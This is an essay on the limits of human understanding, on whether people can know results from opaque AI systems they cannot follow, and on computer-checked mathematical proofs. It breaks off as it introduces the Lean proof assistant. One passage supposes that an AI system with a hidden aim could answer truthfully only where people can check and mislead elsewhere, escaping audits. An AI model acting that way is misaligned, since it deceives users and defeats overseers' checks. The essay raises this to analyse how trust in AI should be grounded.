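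People could therefore have a correct theory that nobody intuitively understands. Boudry and colleagues think Chomsky overlooks this possibility, and they pose a dilemma for the mysterians. If people count as cognitively closed to the quantum world, then closure is compatible with excellent science and is much less alarming than it sounds. If people don't count as closed to it, then their being bewildered by consciousness is very weak evidence that they are closed to consciousness.

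Imaginative understanding is a more demanding standard than ordinary understanding. Someone who follows the sliding argument can explain why a tesseract has 32 edges and use the same method in five dimensions, so she understands something about tesseracts even if she can't picture one. Theories that nobody can picture are common, and people often understand them quite well. Having a correct theory but only being able to feed in numbers and read off answers would be a greater loss. Boudry and colleagues' distinction also allows for this, but neither of their examples shows it.

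Chomsky gives a historical example that both sides can use. Galileo and his contemporaries counted a theory as intelligible only if a craftsman could in principle build a machine that worked that way, with parts pushing on one another. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, which Newton himself thought was absurd, but physicists accepted his theory anyway. In Chomsky's view, they quietly lowered their aim from understanding the world to having theories about it that they could understand.

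Boudry and colleagues are more hopeful about such episodes. They point out that people once found it bizarre that the earth moves or that invisible organisms can kill, but now find these ideas natural. Specialists in relativity likewise develop an intuition for curved space-time after years of practice. Chomsky, however, quotes the nineteenth-century historian Friedrich Lange, who thought that people had merely become accustomed to forces that act at a distance. Lange has a point, since familiarity can make a puzzle seem less strange without solving it. But people can also use Newton's theory to explain the tides and to work out how they would change if the moon were twice as heavy. Einstein later replaced action at a distance with curved space-time, using geometry that did not exist in Newton's day. At least part of Newton's difficulty, then, was that he lacked concepts that people later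 acquired.

### Limits that people have worked around

Boudry and colleagues also distinguish hard limits, where progress stops completely, from soft ones, where each step takes more effort than the last but no step is impossible. They expect any limits on science to be soft. Research may become so expensive and slow that it yields very little, without anyone reaching a point where the human brain can go no further.

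They give quantum mechanics as an example of how people make their way through a swamp. A beginner has to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results, while an expert can often sense that a conclusion is wrong before finding the mistake. This sense comes partly from comparisons with familiar things, such as water waves, and partly from knowing more than one mathematical version of the theory. Each comparison fails somewhere, but another may work there.

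They also distinguish between a bare brain and one that has help. Just as instruments let people detect ultraviolet light, writing extends memory, mathematics lets people reason about things nobody can picture, and computers carry out calculations no person could finish. Colleagues may be the most important aid. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited the earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that creatures adapted to slow movement and medium-sized objects would never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been right about the bare brain, but people came to understand curved space-time with the help of such aids.

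They argue from this that the burden of proof lies with the mysterians. To show that people will never solve a problem, a mysterian would have to show that no possible combination of aids, including those not yet invented, would bring them any closer. McGinn would also need to know a good deal about consciousness to be sure that the human mind cannot grasp it, and on his own view people cannot have some of that knowledge.

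This is a good reply to anyone who claims to have identified a permanent mystery, but it does less to show that there are none. The history of science records problems that people managed to recognise and solve. If there are truths that people cannot even ask about, they do not appear in that record as failures. The aids also do different jobs. Algebra helps its user to think, but the computers that do "the heavy lifting" in climate models, which Boudry and colleagues also count as aids, may give scientists only the answer.

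### A theorem that no one person holds

Boudry and colleagues suggest that a group can understand what none of its members does. They say that probably no single scientist understands everything involved in the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, but that the scientific community does. The classification of the finite simple groups in mathematics is an even clearer case.

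In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations that leave a square looking the same. Groups that do not break down into smaller ones are called simple, and every finite group is built from simple groups, roughly as every whole number is a product of primes. By the classification theorem, each finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The largest exception, the Monster, contains about 8 × 10⁵³ operations.

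A mathematics student can learn what the theorem classifying the finite simple groups means, but its proof is much harder to learn. About a hundred mathematicians wrote it, mostly between the 1950s and 2004, in several hundred papers totalling more than 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who did much to organise the work, announced in 1983 that it was finished, but one part depended on a long manuscript that its author had never completed. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of about 1,200 pages. Other specialists have been writing a shorter version of the whole proof, partly because they fear that the people who understand the original will die before anyone younger has learned it.

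The obstacle here is the proof's length. A trained mathematician could understand any part of it with enough time, and a few specialists know how the main parts fit together. The community can reasonably be said to understand why the theorem is true, as long as this means that for each part, someone can explain it and someone can connect it to the rest. On that reading, the community's understanding depends on that of its members and can disappear with them. It can also be incomplete without most members noticing, as it was in 1983.

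A group can understand a proof by combining what its members understand, but each of them must understand some of it. If a program had produced a 10,000-page proof and nobody had studied it, it would be misleading to say that the community understood the proof, even if another program had checked every line.

### Whether people can understand anything understandable

Boudry and colleagues compare other animals to adding machines, which have fixed limits, and people to universal computers, which can run any program. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch uses a similar idea to argue for a much stronger claim, that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that can be understood.

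Deutsch's argument begins with a result from the theory of computation. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that the laws of physics allow such a machine to simulate any physical object, including a brain. An alien mind or an AI could then differ from a human mind in its speed, memory and program. People can make up for limited speed and memory with computers and paper, and they can learn new ways of thinking. Deutsch concludes that no mind could understand something that people in principle cannot. He says that supposing otherwise means supposing that the world is not fully explicable, which he compares to believing in the supernatural.

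Chomsky replies that something can be infinite and still have limits. English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is a Greek sentence, and the infinite set of whole numbers leaves out fractions. This is a good answer to the argument that people have no limits merely because their search for explanations could go on for ever. It does not answer Deutsch's main argument, because a universal computer can run every program, not just infinitely many of them.

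The difficulty is that running a program may not bring understanding. Suppose that aliens understand a theory of physics that baffles everyone on earth, and send a program that reproduces an alien's thoughts about it. A very patient woman could carry out the program by hand, writing and erasing symbols as instructed. After many lifetimes she would have performed every step of the alien's reasoning, but she might have no idea that it was about physics. Similarly, a pupil can do long multiplication by drill without understanding why the method works. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding, using the similar case of a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese.

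Searle's critics reply that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper might understand Chinese. Perhaps it would, and perhaps the woman and her paper would together contain an alien that understands the theory. That would not support Deutsch's claim that *people* can understand it, because the woman still does not.

Deutsch has a better reply. He thinks people come to understand things by guessing at explanations and criticising them, not by following instructions blindly. The woman could question the simulated alien, try out her own versions of its ideas and gradually build up the concepts she lacked. This may well be possible, but it does not follow from the fact that she can run any program. A laptop can run any program too, but a chess program running on it cannot play Go. To show that people are universal explainers, Deutsch would have to show that human thinking is universal like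 the laptop, rather than limited like the chess program, and the theory of computation does not settle that.

Deutsch's claim is therefore a conjecture. The history of science gives it some support, since people have repeatedly acquired concepts that their ancestors lacked. But the claim allows people unlimited time and memory, so an explanation that would take a million years to learn counts as understandable in Deutsch's sense, even though nobody would ever understand it.

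### Distinctions for which people have no concept

AI may already use concepts that people lack. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether large language models make internal distinctions that no human concept adequately captures. They point out that researchers usually look inside a model for something they can already name, such as truthfulness or refusal. These methods would tend to miss any distinctions that nobody could name.

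One hypothetical example from Pierucci and colleagues is a feature inside a model that responds to a deceptive promise in a conversation, a deceptive cadence in music and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. A person might describe the common element as a broken expectation, but the feature might correspond to something more specific that this phrase only approximates. Researchers could find such a feature, strengthen or suppress it and measure the effect on what the model writes without being able to say what the feature means. Pierucci and colleagues propose ways to look for such features but do not report a confirmed case.

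They also argue mathematically that if a model has infinitely many possible internal states, some distinctions among them have no finite description. A distinction divides the states into those that have some property and those that do not, and there are more ways to divide infinitely many states than there are finite descriptions. But a real network stores its numbers with limited precision, so it has only finitely many states. If it has N states, there are 2^N ways to divide them, and a list of states could in principle describe each one. A group of just 20 on-off units has 1,048,576 states, so the number of ways to divide them has more than 315,000 digits.

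For real networks, the argument shows that most possible distinctions would take far too long to describe. It does not show that people cannot form the concepts. Pierucci and colleagues themselves say that most of these distinctions are arbitrary and play no part in what a model does. If researchers found a useful distinction that had no name, people might just not have learned it yet. To establish closure, researchers would need evidence that teaching fails, and failing to find the right word is much weaker evidence.

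### When there may be nothing to grasp

People may sometimes be unable to explain a result because no short explanation exists. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, attributes this to computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if finding out what it will do takes about as much work as going through its steps.

Wolfram's best-known examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to a fixed rule. In the one he calls rule 30, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. If the left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black when either it or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the cell becomes black only when both it and its right neighbour are white. Starting from one black cell, the first six rows look like this, with # for black:

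```
. . . . . # . . . . .
. . . . # # # . . . .
. . . # # . . # . . .
. . # # . # # # # . .
. # # . . # . . . # .
# # . # # # # . # # #
```

The middle column begins black, black, white, black, black, black, and continues in what looks like a series of coin tosses. A child could work out the next row, but no one knows a way to find the colour of the millionth cell in that column without doing roughly as much work as filling in the rows.

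An equally simple rule can behave very differently. Suppose a cell becomes black when exactly one of its two neighbours is black. After 1,024 steps from a single black cell, only two cells are black, each 1,024 places from the starting point. The pattern matches the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, in which each number is the sum of the two above it. A person who knows this can find the answer without drawing the rows and explain why it is right.

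Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, argues that irreducibility limits machines as much as people. He thinks that most systems with complicated behaviour perform computations as sophisticated as those of any brain or computer trying to predict them, so no predictor can consistently get ahead of them. He also trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's behaviour and asked it to continue new ones. It usually succeeded with simple patterns but got the details of complicated ones wrong. The network had only about 800,000 adjustable numbers, so its failure proves little about larger ones. The argument depends mainly on Wolfram's general principle, which is a conjecture. Even whether the middle column of rule 30 has a shortcut is an open question, and Wolfram has offered a prize to anyone who can settle it.

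If he is right, a user who learns the colour of the millionth cell from a computer has learned something she could not have worked out by hand. She can understand the claim, the rule, and why running the rule gives the answer. But she cannot have a short account of why that cell is black and not white, and neither could an alien or a more powerful AI. McGinn's monkey is in a different position, because an account of electrons exists and the monkey cannot understand it.

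Irreducible systems still contain regularities, which Wolfram calls pockets of reducibility, and he thinks science consists largely of finding them. Rule 30 has one along its left edge. From the third row on, every row begins black, black, white, and the fourth cell alternates between white and black from one row to the next, forever. This follows from the rule, and anyone can check it in a few minutes. But this regularity is easy to overlook in the printed pattern, and others may be much harder to find. So people who fail to explain a machine's result usually can't tell whether no short explanation exists or they haven't found it yet.

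## Whether a person can know what they cannot follow

A user may understand and believe a machine's result even when nobody can explain it. Suppose Clara, an engineer, asks an AI system whether a new steel will crack at −40 °C. The system answers that it will, and adds several hundred pages of calculation that she cannot follow. She believes the answer, and it is true. She knows it only if her belief is justified, and philosophers disagree about what justification requires.

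### Reliable sources

Reliabilists judge whether a belief is justified by looking at how it was formed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes in detail the best-known version, which comes from a 1979 paper by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Goldman noticed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to false beliefs, while sight, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true ones. He proposed that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields a high proportion of true beliefs. He left the proportion vague, though it has to be well above one half. The believer does not have to know that the process is reliable or be able to explain why it is.

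When people infer one belief from another, Goldman also requires that the belief they start from be justified. Clara reads on her screen that the steel will crack, and infers that it will. Her eyesight justifies her belief about what the screen says, and the step from the screen to the steel is reliable if the system is. Goldman's theory therefore counts her as justified, and unless she is right merely by luck, she knows that the steel will crack. She would know this just as well if the system had printed only the word "yes" instead of pages of calculation.

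### Norman and Truetemp

The philosopher Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the story of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York City. The belief is true, but no image or feeling comes with it. BonJour thinks Norman is clearly not justified in holding it.

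Keith Lehrer's 1990 example replaces clairvoyance with a machine. A surgeon secretly implants a tiny thermometer and computer in Truetemp's head, and the device gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. Truetemp accepts these thoughts without asking where they come from or checking them against an ordinary thermometer. Lehrer says that Truetemp has correct information but does not know that it is correct, and so does not know the temperature.

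The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies that reliabilists have made. One is Goldman's later suggestion that people judge beliefs by consulting mental lists of processes they consider reliable and unreliable. Clairvoyance resembles processes that most people list as unreliable, so they refuse to credit Norman even after hearing that his power never fails. This explains the reaction to Norman, but it makes Clara's case depend on who is judging her, since some people list AI as reliable and others list it as unreliable.

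Jack Lyons replies instead that a belief not based on inference must come from a system, such as sight, that developed through both learning and inborn constraints. Norman's power seems to have come from nowhere, so it does not qualify. This condition does not apply to Clara, because she infers her belief from what she reads on the screen.

Suppose instead that Norman writes down his hunches about the President for two years, compares them with the newspapers and finds that all of them were right. He still has no idea how his power works, but few people would call his next hunch irrational, because he now has evidence of its reliability that BonJour's Norman lacked. Clara resembles this Norman if she knows what kind of system she is using and how well it has done on earlier questions about steel. Someone who repeats the answers of a chatbot she has never checked and knows nothing about is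 closer to the original Norman. She may be worse off, since Norman had no evidence that powers like his make mistakes.

BonJour's objection is therefore compatible with Clara knowing that the steel will crack. But it suggests that she needs some reason to trust the system, even if she doesn't need to understand its calculation.

### Taking an expert's word

People learn most of what they know from others, often without being able to check it. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that this is true even of scientists at work. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it. Hardwig thought that either only the group knows the result in such a case, or its members know it "vicariously", without having all the evidence. He was willing to say that people can know things vicariously, perhaps without fully understanding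 them.

Clara's case may not meet a condition that Hardwig set. In a passage that Duede quotes, he wrote that "the chain of appeals to authority must end somewhere", and that it must end with someone who has the necessary evidence. A physicist's trust in a colleague is sound only if some colleague in the chain has seen the data. If a team of engineers could divide up and confirm the system's several hundred pages, Clara's chain could end with those engineers. If nobody can assess the calculation, her chain ends with a machine, and Hardwig's condition is met only if a machine can have evidence.

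In 2001 Goldman listed ways for a novice to judge an expert, which *The emergent basis of expert trust* summarises as examining track records, looking for agreement in the discipline and comparing the strength of arguments. Tyler Burge had already argued, in a 1993 paper, that people do not need any such check to begin with. They are entitled to accept what someone presents as true, provided they can understand it and have no stronger reason to doubt it. He argued that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, which is, other things being equal, a guide to the truth. This entitlement is a right to believe something, and people can have it without being able to explain it, as children do when they learn from their parents.

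Burge's principle seems to cover the sentence on Clara's screen, because she can understand it. But an intelligible sentence is a weaker sign of a rational source when it comes from a language model, which learned to write by predicting text and can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Anyone who knows this has a reason for doubt, and such a reason overrides the entitlement Burge describes, so Clara needs positive evidence that the system is accurate about steel. The principle may still entitle a user who has never heard that these systems make things up to believe the sentence, but it would be odd if that user knew more than Clara because she was less informed.

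### When nobody can answer for the result

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that AI does not fit into the relationships on which Hardwig's picture depends. She distinguishes trust from reliance. A climber relies on her rope and is disappointed if it breaks, but only a person can betray her. Scientists who use results they cannot check have to trust their colleagues, in this stronger sense, not to invent data and to make acceptable choices between risks. Training, peer review and careful records make this trust reasonable, although each requires some trust in the people who carry it out.

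People can use ordinary instruments they do not understand by trusting the people who do. Someone who crosses a bridge trusts its engineers, and a biologist can trust the experts who understand how her microscope works. Koskinen argues that if even the developers of an AI system cannot follow how it reaches its results, nobody can take full and informed responsibility for those results.

She illustrates the danger with an experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues, who designed a round, brightly coloured patch that anyone could print and place in a scene. Image classifiers then labelled the picture a toaster, whatever else was in it. A scientist would notice if a classifier labelled a seagull a toaster, but might miss an equally bad mistake that looked plausible.

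Koskinen also considers whether a scientist and an AI system could form a single extended agent, with the scientist taking responsibility for both. Some philosophers allow this only if the human part can notice when something goes wrong, which the system's opacity often prevents. Andy Clark drops that requirement because people do not monitor their own memories either. Koskinen answers that "I remember it that way" is not a justification in science. However a scientist reached a conclusion, she has to give reasons that others can examine, and she may have none for the output of an opaque system.

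Her argument is strongest where a system trades one value against another in a way nobody intended. A network that reads scans might miss more tumours in young patients in exchange for fewer false alarms in old ones. If no developer chose that trade-off or knows about it, nobody can defend it.

Koskinen may ask for too much understanding elsewhere. A police dog's handler cannot explain how its nose tells one powder from another, but she can take responsibility for its training and for an honest record of its mistakes. Developers can take responsibility for an AI system in the same way, at least for what they have tested. Koskinen's conclusion is also about how science should organise trust, and it leaves open whether Clara knows that the steel will crack. Having no one to blame for a mistake does not by itself make a mistake more likely, though people who expect blame may be more careful.

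### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) accept that people cannot follow many computer simulations. They apply Goldman's theory to argue that a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. They borrow his comparison with an espresso machine, in which a good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, but a lucky one from a bad machine does not.

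They depart from Goldman in one respect. He does not require anyone to show that a reliable process is reliable. Durán and Formanek agree that a researcher can know something by using a reliable simulation, but if she claims that the simulation is reliable, she has to give reasons. They describe four places to find them:

- Verification compares the program with the mathematical model it is meant to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements.
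- Robustness analysis asks whether models with different structures give the same result. One team compared two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people while the other was built from whole populations.
- A history of successes and failures shows which methods have worked before.
- Expert knowledge helps people to choose and judge a model, though Durán and Formanek consider it rather weak support on its own.

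Each of these must be reliable too. A simulation that needs random numbers, for example, can be no more reliable than the program that generates them. Durán and Formanek call the result a "retrospective reliability chain" and admit they cannot say where it ends. This is less damaging than it sounds, since every theory of justification has trouble saying where reasons stop, and a chain that runs through measurements soon reaches things people can check. The problem would be more serious if the chain ran from one opaque AI system to another.

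Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and argues that high accuracy is not enough to justify believing a system's output. His example is a 2016 neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. By their measure, it was right about 95 percent of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it did no better than chance, which suggested that it had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán denies that these results justified anyone in judging from his face that a particular man was a criminal. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection with what is known about either. Besides high accuracy, Durán therefore wants evidence that a system fits established science and has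 survived debate among scientists.

Durán also rejects the idea that users must see how a system reached its output. The company BenevolentAI used a search system to look for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, and the system picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib. It could display the connections it had used, including the drug's effect on a protein associated with the virus's entry into cells. Durán thinks that using a system's own functions to justify its output is circular. This seems too strong for baricitinib, because biologists could test the claim about the protein in a laboratory. Seeing a system's workings is useful when it gives people something new to check.

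Critics have attacked computational reliabilism on several grounds. Koskinen objects that it ignores the difference between trust and reliance. *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt* blames poor software engineering for much of the trouble with simulations and rejects the idea that they are superior authorities. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also hides details so that programmers can work on one part without thinking about the rest. Neater code would do little to help with neural networks, since nobody wrote the rules they follow.

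Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises the problem that a device's reliability depends on features inside it, while computational reliabilism looks for evidence outside it. The objection has some force, because a network that recognises tumours and one that recognises a hospital's scanner can have the same makers, test score and approving experts. Defenders can answer that testing both networks on scans from another hospital would distinguish them without anyone looking inside either, though someone would first have to suspect that a network was relying on the scanner.

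Durán's indicators are also limited because they work best where people already know a lot. They could expose the face classifier because people know what makes someone a criminal. If an AI system produced a correct result far beyond current science, nobody could yet tell whether it fitted, and its strangeness would count against it.

A recent statement of the theory makes a weaker claim. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), reliability gives people "defeasible reasons" (reasons that later evidence can overturn) to use a system's output in their decisions and further thinking. Clara could have such reasons without knowing that the steel will crack, and they might be enough to make her test a sample before she builds anything.

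### Why the familiar justifications may fail

Duede argues that none of the usual grounds for relying on something carries over to deep learning. Scientists can infer little about a particular network from the record of deep learning in general, partly because nobody has counted the failed attempts. A good score for one network is not enough either, because networks with the same score can differ. Since the networks are opaque, scientists can't weed out the bad ones as they normally would, by examining how each model represents its subject. Nor can they rely on a network as they would on an instrument or an expert, because nobody can point to a physical law, a sound method or a set of reasons behind its answers.

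Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning. He sees the most promising justification in experimenting on the networks themselves, as scientists do with other things they do not understand. He also sees no problem when a network only suggests an idea and scientists then confirm it by other means.

A reliabilist can accept much of this and still say that Clara knows. Duede asks what justifies the belief that a network is reliable, while Goldman's theory requires only that it be reliable. A child who sees a tree knows that it is there, although she has no justified beliefs about eyesight. But Clara's firm has to decide whether to use the steel, and for that it needs a justified belief that the network is reliable. Duede is right that a good record cannot justify confidence in every use of a network, but it can justify a good deal of confidence within the range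 of questions that people have checked.

### What 300 correct answers show

Suppose the firm picks 300 questions at random from those it has put to the system, tests the steels in a laboratory and finds no wrong answers. If the system gave wrong answers 1 percent of the time, its chance of getting all 300 right would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. Statisticians would say the firm can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is no more than about 1 percent.

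A simple rule for calculating such limits is to divide 3 by the number of checks. A firm that needed an error rate below one in a million would have to make about 3 million checks without finding a mistake. A system that is wrong once in 200 answers would pass all 300 of 300 checks about 22 percent of the time, so a perfect score does not rule out errors.

The result also depends on how the firm chose the system. If it tested 100 systems that were each wrong 1 percent of the time, about five of them would get perfect scores by chance. The firm would learn little by picking one of the five and quoting its score, though it could test that system again on 300 new questions.

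Small error rates also add up in long chains of reasoning. If a conclusion depends on 100 separate answers, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, all of them will be right only about 37 percent of the time. The low error rate on single answers is therefore much weaker evidence for a result that takes hundreds of pages to reach.

All these figures apply only to questions like those the firm checked, and it is hard to say which questions count as alike. Philosophers call this the generality problem. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* gives the example of someone who sees a maple tree through a transparent obstruction. She is using her eyes, which is fairly reliable, identifying a maple by the look of its leaves, which is more reliable, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually unreliable. Goldman's theory cannot be applied to her belief until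 someone specifies which of these processes matters. Similarly, Clara is believing a computer, believing this system, and believing this system about steels in extreme cold, and each may have a different error rate.

In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman (2023) uses AI to make this problem harder. A typical AI system is reliable over a fairly large range of inputs but unreliable over the full range of possible inputs. He argues that reliabilists should not count every possible use of a process when measuring reliability, and that defining the process more narrowly will not solve the problem.

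IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, shows why the range matters. Durán treats it as a success in the United States, though he notes reports that many of the claims about it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched those of local doctors. Treatment may reasonably differ between countries, so the mismatch does not prove that Watson was wrong, but a Danish hospital could not use its American record to decide whether to follow its advice.

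### Questions that nobody can check

The firm can check the system's answers about cold steel, but it may also want to know which steels will survive fifty years in the sea. Suppose a fifth of the firm's questions are long-term ones like this, which it cannot test. All 300 checks must then come from the other four-fifths. If the system were right about every testable question and wrong about every long-term one, its score would be perfect even though a fifth of its answers were wrong.

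Such a sharp division is unlikely, but there are reasons to expect some difference. People can check answers to a question when they have a method for answering it, and using that method usually produces worked examples that a system can learn from. Questions whose answers people cannot check tend to lack such examples, and they may also need longer reasoning or unfamiliar concepts. People also cannot easily list the differences that matter and test for each one. Ratti (2026) points out in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that it is often impossible to describe what a network uses for its predictions in terms that people understand, which makes its errors hard to anticipate.

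The firm could still gather some evidence by comparing the system's predictions for one, five and ten years with what happens to real steel. If the error rate stayed low throughout, that would be a reason, though not an especially strong one, to expect a fairly low rate at fifty years.

The calculation also assumes that whether an answer is checked does not depend on whether it is wrong. This is true of a thermometer's readings but may not be true of a dishonest bookkeeper's accounts, because she can keep honest accounts for the branches that auditors visit and steal from the rest. Ten years of clean audits would then provide little evidence about the other branches. Auditors deal with this by choosing branches at random and arriving without warning, which works as long as the bookkeeper cannot predict their choice.

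An AI system could create the same problem if its training had given it some aim other than giving true answers. It might answer accurately whenever people could check and inaccurately when that served its aim better. Rewarding answers that satisfy people has a similar effect wherever people cannot tell true from false, even if the system has nothing like a plan. Surprise checks do not help, because they can only cover questions that someone is able to check. The firm would need separate evidence about the system's aims, from its training or its inner workings, and opacity makes such evidence hard to get.

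### Knowledge without a knower

Karl Popper thought that philosophers paid too much attention to what particular people know. In a 1967 lecture called "Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject", he distinguished people's beliefs from "objective knowledge", his term for the theories, problems and arguments that exist in books and journals whether or not anyone is thinking about them. One of his examples was a set of books of logarithms that a computer has calculated and printed. Library readers find the books too cumbersome, and nobody ever looks at many of the figures, but Popper held that each figure is still objective knowledge.

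AI could produce large collections of results that nobody reads, and many of those results might be knowledge in Popper's sense. But his example, a book of logarithms, is an easy one, because anyone who knows what a logarithm is can understand an entry. Popper required that somebody be able, at least in principle, to grasp what a book contains, though he did not require the reader to be human. He imagined that visitors from space might one day read the books of an extinct humanity. So a result that no person could ever grasp might still count as knowledge if some other kind of mind could grasp it.

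According to Ratti, Humphreys went further and sketched a notion of "machine knowledge", meaning what can be known from a machine's point of view. It could include patterns that people cannot interpret. Humphreys feared that this would push people out of the centre of science. Ratti replies that people still control other important parts of research that uses machine learning.

The unread tables are a slightly awkward example for Popper's own theory. He thought that knowledge consists of guesses that have survived attempts to refute them, and nobody has tried to refute a figure that nobody has looked at. People can only have tested the program and some of the other figures. They trust the unread figure for the same reason Clara's firm trusts the system's next answer, but with better grounds, because mathematicians understand how to calculate logarithms.

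Calling a result objective knowledge does not mean that anyone knows it. The owner of an AI system does not know everything it has printed, just as a librarian does not know everything in her library. To know a claim, a person has to believe it, and she cannot believe it if she has no idea what it means. She may still know something about the claim. If a trustworthy friend points to a sentence in Finnish and says that it is true, someone who reads no Finnish can come to know that it is true without knowing what it means.

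## Mathematical proofs that machines have checked and nobody has followed

Someone who reads no Finnish has to trust a friend who says a Finnish sentence is true, but a mathematical answer can come with evidence that lets a stranger check it. In October 1903, Frank Cole gave a talk to the American Mathematical Society, reportedly without saying a word. He worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 on the blackboard, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. Both calculations gave 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, and the audience applauded.

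Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, but his test did not reveal any factors. Every factor has to be one more than a multiple of 134, and the smaller of the two factors Cole found is the 1,445,580th such number after 1. Trying these numbers in order would take more than a million long divisions. Cole had better methods, but he is said to have spent "three years of Sundays" on the search. His audience could check the result in a few minutes by multiplying the two factors.

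Cole's factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 are a certificate, which is information supplied with an answer that lets others check it with far less work than finding it would take. A certificate is just as good if its author guessed it. It also need not explain the answer. Multiplying Cole's factors shows that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, but doesn't show why it isn't when 2⁶¹ − 1 is.

One multiplication can settle a claim about one number, but a claim about every possible map needs a proof. That proof can certify the claim only if a person or a machine can check it.

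### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. The idea of their proof is easy to follow. If some maps needed five colours, at least one of them would have the fewest countries. That map could not contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, merging that country into one of its neighbours would produce a smaller map that could be coloured with four colours. The three neighbours would use at most three of them, leaving a colour for the country when it was restored.

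Many maps contain no such country, so Appel and Haken needed other arrangements that a smallest five-colour map cannot contain. They drew up a list of nearly 2,000 and argued, largely by hand, that any such map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then spent about 1,200 hours confirming that none of them could occur in a smallest five-colour map. So no map needs five colours, but nobody could go through the computer's part of the proof by hand.

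In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians meant by "proof". A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read through it and check it for herself. Nobody had surveyed the computer's calculations. Mathematicians accepted them because they believed, based on experience, that the machine and its program had worked properly. Philosophers had usually regarded mathematical knowledge as a priori, or independent of observation, but Tymoczko concluded that the four-colour theorem rested partly on something like an experiment.

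Tymoczko imagined a group of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. Simon proves many theorems that the others can follow, then starts announcing results that are too hard for them. They accept these too, and "Simon says" becomes a normal step in Martian proofs. He thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better evidence about computers than the Martians have about Simon.

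### Replies to Tymoczko

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that being surveyable is not part of what makes it a proof. A proof too long for one reader may be manageable for a more patient one, and it would be odd if its status as a proof depended on who was reading. On Teller's view, Appel and Haken found a new way of checking proofs without changing what a proof is.

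In the same year, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker objected that ordinary proofs also depend on experience whenever they include a calculation. Someone who multiplies on paper trusts that the ink has not changed and that she has not dropped a digit. David Hume had noticed in the eighteenth century that a mathematician grows more confident in a new proof each time he goes over it, and more confident still when his friends approve. If Detlefsen and Luker are right, the four-colour theorem differs from other theorems only in how much its proof relies on experience.

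Tyler Burge, who defended people's right to believe what others tell them, gave a more ambitious reply in 1998. He distinguishes what makes a belief possible from what justifies it. A person needs working eyes to read a proof, but the proof, not her eyesight, justifies her belief. Similarly, her memory of an earlier step keeps it available without adding a premise about how good her memory is. Burge argues that a computer's printout can pass on a mathematical result in much the same way, so a reader could know the result a priori.

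Burge's argument works best when nobody has a particular reason to doubt the machine. If someone learns that an earlier version of the program contained an error, she needs evidence that the programmers have fixed it, and that evidence is empirical. Mathematicians who defend computer proofs usually cite evidence of this kind, such as agreement between programs written by different people. Tymoczko therefore seems right about why mathematicians trust these proofs, and Teller seems right that their reasons for trusting them do not affect what a proof is.

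Evidence from experience can be stronger than human checking. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recalls the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that relied heavily on computers. Twelve referees for a leading journal worked on it for four years and reported that they were 99 percent sure it was correct. Hales then set out to have a machine check everything, including the human argument as well as the calculations, and finished in 2014. Georges Gonthier had completed a similar check of the four-colour theorem in 2005.

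### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Hales and Gonthier used proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. The proof assistant that mathematicians now use most is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013. A proof in Lean goes through four stages:

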